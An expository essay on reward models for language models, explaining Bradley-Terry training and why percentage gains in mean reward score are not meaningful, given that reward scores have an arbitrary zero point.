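# Why percentage gains in reward model scores say little about model quality

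## Reward models and the scores they produce

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single number, called a reward score, to a language model's answer to a request. Developers train it on human judgments about which of two answers is better. They then use it in place of human judges to guide the training of chatbots, choose among candidate answers, and measure whether a new method improves on an old one. Papers on alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, sometimes report that improvement as a percentage, such as a 20% rise in average reward. How informative such a percentage is depends on what kind of number a reward score is, which in turn depends on how developers produce it.

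### How people compare responses

A language model handles text in small chunks called tokens. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, appends it, and repeats these steps until the response is complete. The user's text is the prompt, x, and the model's answer is the response, y. Because picking a token usually involves chance, one prompt can lead to many different responses, some far more probable than others. Researchers therefore treat the language model as a probability distribution over responses and call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They write π(y | x) for the probability that policy π answers prompt x with response y.

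A program can check the responses to some prompts, but not to many others. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives the example of two chatbots that each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader can still say which is better.

That reader could also grade each poem alone, from 1 to 5. But Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people find it much simpler to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score. Comparisons also pick up differences that grades miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of judgment on the same responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

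The format of the comparison varies. Wang and colleagues offered six options, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, with no ties. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the prompt x, the winning response y_w and the losing response y_l. People often disagree about the winner (Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time), so a sensible model of their choices has to predict probabilities.

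### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to do so is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which analysts have long used to rank sports teams. Each competitor has a strength, and the gap between two strengths fixes the chance that one beats the other. In reward modeling the competitors are responses to the same prompt. Write r(x, y) for the reward score of response y to prompt x. The model assumes that

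P(a person prefers y1 to y0) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y0)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Read in the other direction, the gap is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), a quantity that statisticians call the logit. (Machine learning researchers also use "logit" more loosely, for a network's raw output before any conversion to a probability.)

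*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which human choices would follow this curve. Every response has a single true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is a slightly different formula, which the psychologist Thurstone proposed in 1927. The logistic version is a convenient approximation that fits well enough, and using it doesn't require believing that human values literally have this shape.

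Sun and colleagues also note that, unlike a competitor in sport, a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. A public leaderboard where people vote between chatbots had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, enough to estimate a strength for each model. A single comparison is not enough to estimate a response's strength, so developers have a neural network compute the score from the text of the prompt and the response, and adjust the network until its scores fit all the comparisons together.

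Fitting means making a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average over the dataset. For one comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person actually made.

Lambert's lecture compares two responses about the capital of France. One is the single word "Paris"; the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer one. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the longer response at 2.1 and the shorter at 0.9. The gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77, so the model predicts that about 77% of people would choose the longer response, which is odds of 3.3 to 1. The loss is −log 0.77, or 0.26. If the annotator had chosen the shorter response, the gap would have been −1.2, the predicted probability of that choice 0.23,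 and the loss 1.46.

The slope of the loss determines how training adjusts the scores. In the first case, training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down, each with a strength of 0.23, the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. In the second case, the strength is 0.77. The two pushes are always equal and opposite because the loss depends only on the gap between the scores, not on their level.

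Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimizing the expected loss recovers the true preference probabilities if people's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model and the network is flexible enough to express it. If the choices do not follow such a model, minimizing the loss recovers the closest approximation that the network can express. In both cases the result is a set of probabilities about pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences, and calls the reward model "not an absolute measurement device".

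### Where the number comes from

Developers rarely build a reward model from nothing. They start from a trained language model, which represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. In a language model the last layer converts the hidden state into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer and had the network output one number instead. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had done much the same two years earlier with what they called a linear head, whose weights started at random values. The network reads the prompt and the whole response, and the head takes the hidden state h at the final token and computes

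r(x, y) = w · h + b,

a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant. Training sets the weights w, along with the rest of the network.

The standard reward model is still a language model with a linear layer on top, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) confirms. The score is the output at the final token, and the outputs at all earlier tokens are not used. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, uses this design with a language model of 72 billion parameters.

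A reward score r(x, y) can be any number, positive or negative, because nothing in its formula limits the range. The logistic function appears only in the training loss, where it acts on the gap between two scores rather than on the score of a single response. One of the comparison methods in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses 12.0 as the score that a good response should reach under a particular reward model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, which left summaries below that average with negative scores.

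Descriptions of reward models sometimes blur the distinction between scores and probabilities. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* begins its chapter on reward models by saying that they output a probability, but the code later in the chapter ends in a plain linear layer, which does not produce probabilities. Applying σ to a score of 2.1 gives 0.89, but this is the predicted probability of beating a response that scores exactly 0, which is uninformative unless the reader knows what such a response looks like. The score is not a grade either, because the scale has no top mark or pass mark.

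Some reward models work on other principles, and a percentage computed from their scores has a different standing:

- **Regression on ratings.** Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that annotators gave to a single response. These scores take their zero and their unit from the rating form. In accuracy the two designs are hard to tell apart: on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the helpfulness-only regression model reached 93.0% and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch 92.7%. A reader has to look up how developers trained a reward model to know what scale it uses.
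- **Rubric scores.** A language model checks a response against a written list of criteria and awards points for each one that it meets.
- **Automatic correctness checks.** A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. The average is then a share of correct responses, and zero means that none were correct. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, networks that learn to predict such results; their output, once it has gone through the logistic function, really is a probability.

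### Targets and test results

The first use of a Bradley-Terry score is as a target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Taken too far, this produces responses that score well and read badly, a failure known as over-optimization. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, the reference policy π_ref. They measure the distance with the KL divergence,

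KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it grows large when the new policy often gives responses that the old one almost never gave. The training objective is then to maximize

(average of r(x, y) over prompts and the policy's responses) − β × (average KL divergence over prompts),

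with β a positive number that the developer picks. A small β lets the policy move further.

Suppose the two answers about Paris are the only possible ones, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Its average reward is (2.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1.5. After training, the policy gives the longer answer 90% of the time, and its average reward is 0.9 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.98. The KL divergence between the two policies is 0.37. With β at 0.1, the average reward has risen by 0.48 and the KL penalty is 0.037.

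Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Lambert reports that most implementations still used such a penalty as of 2026.

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use the reward score during generation. At each step, *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) considers the most probable next tokens. It adds a multiple of the reward score for the text so far, including the candidate token, to the language model's score for that token, then keeps the token with the highest total. The method has no explicit KL penalty, but the language model's score also keeps the text close to what the model would have written without the reward. A cruder method, best-of-n, draws n complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward score.

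Reward models are also used for evaluation. A researcher runs a policy on a set of test prompts, scores every response and takes the mean. Ouyang and colleagues chose among versions of their models this way. They also used it to choose an introductory text to put before prompts. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text, and the one that led to the highest reward score was chosen. Research on decoding methods often reports the mean as a result in its own right. *Collab* (2025) and *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) both list average reward next to win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new method's response to the old one's. Studies differ in which reward model they use for the average. Khanov and colleagues used the same one that had guided their decoding, while *Alignment-Aware Decoding* uses a separate one, trained on more data.

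To turn two such means into a percentage gain, a researcher divides the reward difference by the mean reward of the baseline, the policy or decoding method that serves as the point of comparison:

percentage gain = 100 × (mean reward of new method − mean reward of baseline) / (mean reward of baseline).

For the Paris example this gives 100 × 0.48/1.5, or 32%. The training loss constrains the numerator, which is a gap between scores, but not the denominator, which is an absolute score level.

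Some alignment papers present a percentage gain in reward model score as a main result. For example, Khanov and colleagues state in their abstract that ARGS improved average reward by 19.56% over its baseline.

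## What a percentage increase requires of a scale

A gain of 19.56% means that the new average reward is 1.1956 times the old one. If one plank is 20% longer than another in inches, it is also 20% longer in centimetres, because zero means no length in every unit. On a scale where the zero is only a convention, moving the zero changes the ratio between two values.

### Four types of scale

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. A British committee had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation. In response, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed four types of measurement scale, which differ in how freely one can renumber them without losing information.

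| Type of scale | Example | Permitted renumbering | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Which items share a label |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Order |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Order, and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Length, weight | x′ = ax, with a positive | Order, ratios of differences, and ratios of the values themselves |

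Interval and ratio scales differ only in whether one can add a constant to every value. If the scale remains useful after that addition, Stevens wrote, "it is proof positive that we are not concerned with a ratio scale".

Time gives an example of both interval and ratio scales. Calendars count years from different events, so the ratio of the year 2000 to the year 1000 depends on the calendar. Durations have a true zero, so a twenty-year reign is twice as long as a ten-year reign in every calendar. In general, the differences between values on an interval scale form a ratio scale.

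The philosopher Patrick Suppes turned this idea into a test in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959). A statement about measured quantities is meaningful only if every permitted renumbering leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. In this technical sense, a meaningful statement can be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes the measurement theorist Fred Roberts's example "I weigh more than the elephant in the zoo," which is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight.

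The test also applies to averages. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), part of a dispute about how to evaluate search engines, compares temperatures in Paris and Rome. Paris has the lower arithmetic mean in both Celsius (10.4 against 11.2) and Fahrenheit (50.72 against 52.16). But its geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values, is higher than Rome's in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) and lower in Fahrenheit (46.74 against 48.17). On an interval scale, it is therefore meaningful to compare arithmetic means but not geometric means.

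A percentage gain fails the test for a similar reason. Let the baseline's mean be m0 and the new method's mean m1. Renumbering turns them into am0 + b and am1 + b, and the relative gain becomes

(am1 − am0) / (am0 + b) = (m1 − m0) / (m0 + b/a).

If b is 0, the unit a cancels and the percentage gain stays the same. Any other b changes the gain if the two means differ, and the right choice of b can produce any nonzero percentage, positive or negative.

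### Temperatures and chess ratings

Suppose a day warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, a rise of 100% by the usual formula. In Fahrenheit, the same change is from 50 to 68 degrees, a rise of 36%. In kelvins, which start from the lowest possible temperature, it is from 283.15 to 293.15, a rise of 3.5%. Only the last figure describes a physical ratio. For example, the pressure of a gas in a sealed, rigid container would also rise by about 3.5%. The ratio between two changes, however, is the same in all three units. A rise of 10 degrees Celsius is twice a rise of 5, and the corresponding Fahrenheit rises are 18 and 9.

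Chess ratings are a closer relative of reward scores. In the system named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player's expected score against an opponent, with a draw worth half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. This is the Bradley-Terry curve with a different unit. Only the gap d enters the formula.

If one chess player's rating rises from 1000 to 1200 and another's from 2000 to 2400, both have gained 20%. Against an opponent at their old rating, the first can expect to score 76% and the second 91%, so the same percentage gain corresponds to different amounts of improvement. If the chess federation then added 1000 points to everyone's rating, the predictions and the gains of 200 and 400 points would stay the same, but the percentage gains would shrink to 10% and 13%.

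A percentage makes sense for the odds of winning, which have a true zero. An Elo lead of about 32 points gives odds of 1.2 to 1, which is 20% higher than even odds, at any level of play. Reward models learn from the same kind of formula, which uses only the difference between two scores, so their scores, like Elo ratings, have no true zero.

### The dispute over scale types

Stevens's scheme has been controversial for nearly 80 years. In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson calls the two camps "bureaucrats", who think the type of scale determines which statistical methods are permissible, and "libertarians", who think it places essentially no constraint on statistics.

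The best-known attack is Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993). The paper retells a story by the statistician Frederic Lord about a professor who sells football shirts and is accused of giving first-year students unusually low numbers. The shirt numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them, and the average helps settle the accusation. The paper also describes a raffle won by ticket 126. The number was just a label to anyone checking whether they had won, but to a guest who knew that the organizers had handed out tickets in order from 1, it was also a count of the people who had come.

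Most of this criticism concerns which calculations analysts may perform, especially whether they may average ordinal data. Stevens himself conceded that doing so often leads to fruitful results. Whether a ratio requires a true zero is a separate question, and Velleman and Wilkinson's own advice supports requiring one. They want analysts to explore freely, then check whether they can reasonably expect the data to have the scale that a conclusion requires. "20% better" requires a ratio scale. The raffle number could serve as a count because the guest also knew how the organizers had handed out the tickets, which supplied a zero. Reading a reward score the same way requires a comparable fact about reward scores.

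A stronger objection comes from the operational theory of measurement, described in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996), in which a quantity is whatever a specified procedure yields. If the procedure is to read a Celsius thermometer, it doesn't matter that other scales would give different numbers. By this standard, "mean reward under this reward model rose by 20%" is a valid statement, and anyone with the same network, prompts and responses can confirm it.

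That is correct, but it describes only one network's outputs. Mayo-Wilson separates claims tied to a particular scale, such as "Ada's height in inches is twice Boris's", from claims that mention no scale, such as "Ada is twice as tall as Boris". The second follows from the first because every scale of height gives the same ratio. Such agreement is not guaranteed for reward models, so "20% more reward under this model" does not establish "20% better responses". Hand also holds that effective predictions are what justify operational measurements. In the chess example, the difference in ratings predicted the result, but the percentage predicted very little.

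The other objection is logical. Dzhafarov points out in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* that any unambiguous statement that fails the test can pass it if reworded to spell out the constants it depends on. "Twice as hot in Celsius" becomes "twice as far above the freezing point of water", whose truth doesn't depend on the thermometer used. A 20% gain in reward becomes "the new method's lead over the baseline is 20% of the baseline's lead over a response that scores zero". This claim compares two differences, so it is meaningful on an interval scale. But it is much less impressive, because although everyone knows what freezing water is like, a reader of an alignment paper usually doesn't know what a response that scores zero looks like or why it should be the reference point.

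### Pass rates, rating forms and negative baselines

Some measures of language models have a true zero. If a model solved 200 of 500 mathematics problems before training and 240 after, it solved 20% more, and no renumbering can change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that Stevens later called scales for counts and probabilities, on which even the unit is fixed, "absolute".

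A relative gain in a pass rate can still mislead. A model that goes from 2 solved problems to 4 has improved by 100%, but a little luck could explain that. A model that goes from 400 to 450 out of 500 has improved by only 12.5%, though it has halved its failures. Velleman and Wilkinson note that percentages fit badly into the four types of scale because they have limits at both ends. One consequence is that a gain can be calculated from either successes or failures, and reporting both counts removes the ambiguity. Solving 20% more problems also doesn't make a model 20% more capable, since the extra problems may be easy or hard.

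When people rate helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, zero marks the lowest option rather than an absence of helpfulness. On that scale, a rise in the average rating from 2 to 3 is a 50% gain. If the designer had numbered the same five options from 1 to 5, the rise would have been from 3 to 4, or 33%.

When the baseline's mean reward is negative, the formula gives the wrong sign. If the baseline averages −10 and the new method −6, the new method is 4 points better, but the percentage gain is 100 × 4/(−10), or −40%. Dividing by 10 instead of −10 corrects the sign, but the size of the percentage still depends on where the scale's zero is. When the baseline is exactly 0, as it is for the human-written summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' paper, the percentage is undefined. Baselines slightly above 0 produce very large percentages, most often on single prompts.

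### Whether percentages at least rank methods correctly

The best defence of percentage gains concerns comparisons within a paper. Researchers typically test several methods with one reward model, one set of prompts and one baseline. If the baseline's mean m0 is positive, the percentage gain of a method with mean m is

100 × (m − m0)/m0 = (100/m0) × m − 100.

The baseline mean m0 is the same for every method, so the percentage is the mean reward multiplied by a positive number, minus 100. Ranking methods by percentage therefore gives the same order as ranking them by mean reward. The percentages also preserve the relative sizes of the gains. A method with a 30% gain has a reward difference 1.5 times that of a method with a 20% gain, and this ratio stays the same under any permitted renumbering that keeps the baseline positive.

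The defence succeeds for the ranking. As Hand notes, the claim that one mean is greater than another is meaningful on interval scales, and a percentage that only rescales the means inherits this. But the size of the figure is another matter. Take a baseline with a mean reward of 1.5 and three methods with means of 1.8, 1.95 and 2.4. Adding the same constant to every score changes no difference between scores and no predicted preference, with the following effect on the percentages:

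| Constant added to every score | Baseline mean | Gain of method A | Gain of method B | Gain of method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 8.5 | 10.0 | 3% | 4.5% | 9% |
| −1.4 | 0.1 | 300% | 450% | 900% |
| −2 | −0.5 | −60% | −90% | −180% |

In the first three rows, C beats B, B beats A, and C's gain is always three times A's. In the last row, the baseline is negative, so the order reverses. The responses are the same in every row, so method A's gain could appear in an abstract as 3%, 20% or 300% without any change in what the language model wrote.

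The mean rewards give the same ranking without the division, and they keep that ranking in the last row, where the percentages reverse it. The defence also fails when a reader compares papers that use different reward models, prompts or baselines. Suppose one paper reports a 20% gain for method A, from the first row of the table, and another reports a 9% gain for method C, from the second row. A reader who went by the percentages would choose A, although C's reward difference is three times as large.

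## Why the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary

A chess federation can add 1000 points to every rating without changing any predictions. The developer of a reward model has even more freedom, because people normally compare only responses to the same prompt. The developer can add one number to every score for the question about Paris and another to every score for the goldfish poem, and the model will still predict the same preferences.

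### Offsets cancel in every comparison

Let C(x), the offset, be any quantity that depends on the prompt x but not on the response. Define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y0) = [r(x, y1) + C(x)] − [r(x, y0) + C(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y0).

The Bradley-Terry probabilities and the training loss depend only on this gap, so they are the same for both reward models. Adding 100 to both scores in the Paris example changes them from 2.1 and 0.9 to 102.1 and 100.9, but the gap stays at 1.2, the prediction at 77% and the loss at 0.26.

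Rankings of several responses don't fix the zero point either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the same result for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. In that model, the chance that a response comes first is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the candidates. An offset of C(x) multiplies each of these terms by e^C(x), which cancels.

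Collecting more comparisons can't determine the zero point, because r and r′ fit any dataset equally well. This is true even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, since the predictions of r and r′ are then wrong in exactly the same way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function "partially identifiable" when even infinite data leave several candidates. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Preference data can at best identify a class of equivalent functions, each with its own zero point.

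Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, explain that if people label single responses as good or bad, a reward model can learn the logit of the probability that a response is good. A score of 2.1 then means an 89% chance that the response is good. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, only the difference between two scores is a logit. They warn that any nonlinear transformation of the raw scores will be sensitive to C(x), an unknown offset that can differ by prompt. Dividing by the baseline's mean score is also sensitive to this offset.

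### The bias gets no training signal

The last layer of a typical reward model computes r(x, y) = w · h + b, where h is the hidden state at the final token. The constant b, which machine learning researchers call a bias, is an offset that is the same for all prompts. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. The slope of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the winner's score and +(1 − p) with respect to the loser's. Raising b by some amount raises both scores by that amount, so the slope with respect to b is

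−(1 − p) + (1 − p) = 0.

For the Paris pair this is −0.23 + 0.23 = 0. The sum is also zero for every other comparison, so b ends training at its starting value unless something other than the preference loss changes it.

Some designs omit the constant b. For example, *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the entries of h. Such scores still have no natural zero, because the hidden states for two responses to the same prompt have a lot in common, and what they share adds the same offset to both scores.

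Suppose one entry of h is 1 whenever the prompt is about geography, and its weight is 0.5. It adds 0.5 to the scores of both answers about Paris. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − p)(h_w − h_l), where h_w and h_l are the hidden states for the winner and the loser. This entry is 1 in both, so the Paris comparison doesn't change its weight. But if the entry also responds to place names in the answers to other prompts, comparisons between those answers might raise its weight to 0.8. Both Paris scores would then rise by 0.3, and the Paris comparison would not reverse the increase.

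### The best policy stays the same

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a policy to maximize average reward minus a KL penalty. Replacing the reward r with r′ = r + C(x) changes the average reward by the mean of C(x) over the prompts. This change is the same for every policy because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so the policy that is best under r is also best under r′.

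Rafailov and colleagues show this with an explicit formula for the best policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), which cancels. In the Paris example, where the reference policy gives each answer half the time, setting β to 0.5 makes the best policy favour the longer answer by e^(1.2/0.5), or about 11 to 1, whatever the offset. Best-of-n also keeps the same response, and ARGS picks the same tokens, because the offset adds the same amount to every candidate's total.

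Offsets can still make training harder. The algorithm estimates its updates from a limited sample of responses, and Rafailov and colleagues note that without a suitable normalization these estimates can be noisy and the learning unstable. Developers therefore have a good reason to shift the scores before training, but it is unrelated to the quality of the responses.

Skalse and colleagues offer a general test for whether this kind of ambiguity matters. It doesn't matter for a given use of a reward function if every function that fits the data gives the same result. By this test, we can ignore the ambiguity when finding the best policy but not when calculating a percentage gain.

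### What offsets do to averages

Suppose a baseline and a new method have mean rewards m0 and m1 on the same test prompts. If we add an offset to both methods' rewards on each prompt, and the offsets average c, the reward difference is still m1 − m0, but the denominator of the percentage gain changes from m0 to m0 + c. Adding c to every reward would have the same effect.

If the two methods answer different prompts, the offsets no longer cancel even in the difference. The difference becomes (m1 − m0) + (c1 − c0), where c1 and c0 are the average offsets over the new method's prompts and the baseline's prompts.

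In an example test set of two prompts, the baseline averages 1.5 on the Paris question and the new method averages 1.98. On the goldfish poem, they average 2.5 and 2.82. The table's rows show three reward models that predict identical preferences.

| Offset, Paris | Offset, goldfish | Baseline mean | New mean | Difference | Percentage gain | New method on Paris minus baseline on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
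| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 20% | −0.52 |
| +5 | −1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 10% | +5.48 |
| −3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 200% | −2.92 |

The difference on the same prompts is 0.4 in every row. The difference in the last column, which compares the methods on different prompts, changes sign between rows. A mean reward from one benchmark therefore can't be compared with one from another, even under the same reward model.

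Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran into this problem in practice in *Poolwise*. They chose a score threshold to keep the top 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer, a set of responses that people had rated for helpfulness. The same threshold kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On a related dataset, HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models. Some of that increase may be because HelpSteer2's responses, which came from different sources, are better, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

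### Trained networks do have a zero

One could object that nobody uses an equivalence class. A published reward model is a file of weights, and its offsets are definite numbers.

That is true, but the percentage is only informative if the process that set those numbers had something to do with quality, and nobody in that process judges that a certain response deserves a score of zero. A programmer chooses the starting values of b and the last layer's weights or draws them at random. Some developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step and pulls b toward zero if they apply it to b. The rest comes from side effects of other comparisons, as in the geography example, and these can depend on the order in which the network processed the data.

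In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and network size, differing only in their random seeds. They wanted to combine several models into one by taking a statistic such as the median or minimum of their scores. These statistics are meaningless if the models have different offsets. For example, if one of five models scores every response about 10 points lower than the others, the minimum is always that model's score, however good or bad the response. The researchers therefore changed the training loss to remove the offsets before combining the scores.

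Published reward models also differ from human raters in how much their scores depend on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of variation in scores that lay between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. It was 34% to 64% for six reward models on HelpSteer2, and about zero for the human ratings of the same responses. So the models gave higher scores overall to responses to some prompts than to others, though people had not rated those responses as more helpful. Three of the six models were trained on comparisons and three on ratings, so training on ratings evidently does not remove the pattern on new data.

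But the same paper has evidence that offsets are not pure noise. On 378 prompts from HelpSteer, where average human ratings vary between prompts, the researchers pooled all the responses and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of twelve other responses written by two small language models. This removes the offset but preserves the ranking within each prompt. Removing pure noise should have improved the selection, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

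A likely explanation is that one network scores all the prompts. If it has learned from many comparisons that garbled or evasive answers lose, it will tend to give such answers low scores even on a prompt where every response is garbled or evasive. The loss doesn't require this, but networks often generalize in such ways. The subtraction also removes more than the offset, because the twelve reference responses are probably worse on hard prompts too.

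The experiment therefore shows that differences in average score between prompts can carry information about quality. But keeping the top 30% of responses depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every score would select the same responses. The experiment thus provides no evidence about where zero should be, and the percentage gain depends on where zero is.

### Setting zero by convention

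A more promising reply is to choose a zero deliberately, like the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale. Developers do this in several ways, mostly to make training more stable.

The simplest way to set the zero point is to adjust the offset b once, after training the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers their contractors had written averaged 0. Other methods set a separate zero point for each prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says that raw scores can have an arbitrary scale and offset, and recommends subtracting the average score of the policy's own responses to the same prompt. The policy's mean reward is then 0, so if that policy is the baseline, the percentage gain is undefined.

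It is also possible to build the convention into the training loss. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small multiple of

(r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

for each comparison. For the Paris pair, the sum is 3.0 and the square is 9. Subtracting 1.5 from both scores gives 0.6 and −0.6, which brings the penalty to 0 and leaves the gap at 1.2. Zero is now halfway between the winner and the loser, so what it means depends on which responses the developer chose to compare. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty to train a reward model for mathematical reasoning that should give high scores to correct solutions and low scores to flawed ones. There, zero lies roughly between right and wrong. In a dataset that compares excellent answers with good ones, a score of zero would indicate a very good answer.

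These penalties are optional. The popular TRL software library has a setting for one, `center_rewards_coefficient`. *BaseReward* (2025), which tested many design choices for reward models that handle images as well as text, tried a zero-centring penalty and left it out of its default training method. A reader who sees a mean reward of 2.0 can't tell from that number whether or how the scores were centred.

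Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It implicitly assigns each response the reward β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. This is the only member of the equivalence class with that form, and it gives a response zero if training has left the response's probability unchanged. On this scale, the reference policy's mean reward is −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so a percentage gain over the reference policy would always have the wrong sign or be undefined.

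The easiest convention to interpret sets zero at the score of a chosen reference response. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues subtracted that score from the score of a new response to the same prompt, which removes C(x) and leaves the log-odds that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. To train a policy to be harmless, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they set zero at an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses to the prompt. About 85% of those responses then score below zero, so their mean reward would usually be negative.

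A 20% gain has a definite meaning when scores are measured relative to a reference answer. It multiplies the log-odds of beating the reference by 1.2, which raises the odds to the power of 1.2. If the baseline's odds of beating the reference are 2 to 1, the gain raises them to 2.3 to 1, and the chance of winning rises from 67% to 70%. If the baseline's odds are 100 to 1, they rise to 251 to 1, and the chance rises from 99.0% to 99.6%. If the baseline is as good as the reference, its log-odds are zero, so a percentage gain is undefined.

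In an example from the same paper, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their centred scores are 4.6 and 6.9, so the second is 50% higher. Yet the researchers write that a person would find little difference between the two if the reference is already good. A different reference would also give a different percentage for the same pair of responses. A convention therefore makes the percentage reproducible and meaningful, but only for readers who know which convention the researcher used.

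### What comparisons across prompts would add

Offsets can vary freely from prompt to prompt because people compare responses only within a prompt. Suppose each response is a dot, and a line joins any two responses that someone has compared. No line joins responses to different prompts, so the comparisons can determine the differences between scores within a prompt, but not how high one prompt's scores are relative to another's. Pukdee and colleagues show that estimates of a score function tend to be better when the dots are well connected. Their measure of connectivity uses only the variation in scores within each prompt, so a dataset can do well on it without determining any offsets.

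Suppose someone also asked people whether the answer about Paris is a better response to its prompt than the goldfish poem is to its own. If these choices follow the Bradley-Terry model too, the probability of choosing the Paris answer is σ(r(x1, y1) − r(x2, y2)), and the offsets cancel only if C(x1) = C(x2). Each such comparison therefore links the scores of two prompts. With exact probabilities, 999 comparisons that connect all 1,000 prompts would be enough to fix their offsets relative to one another. Real choices are noisy, so it would take many more.

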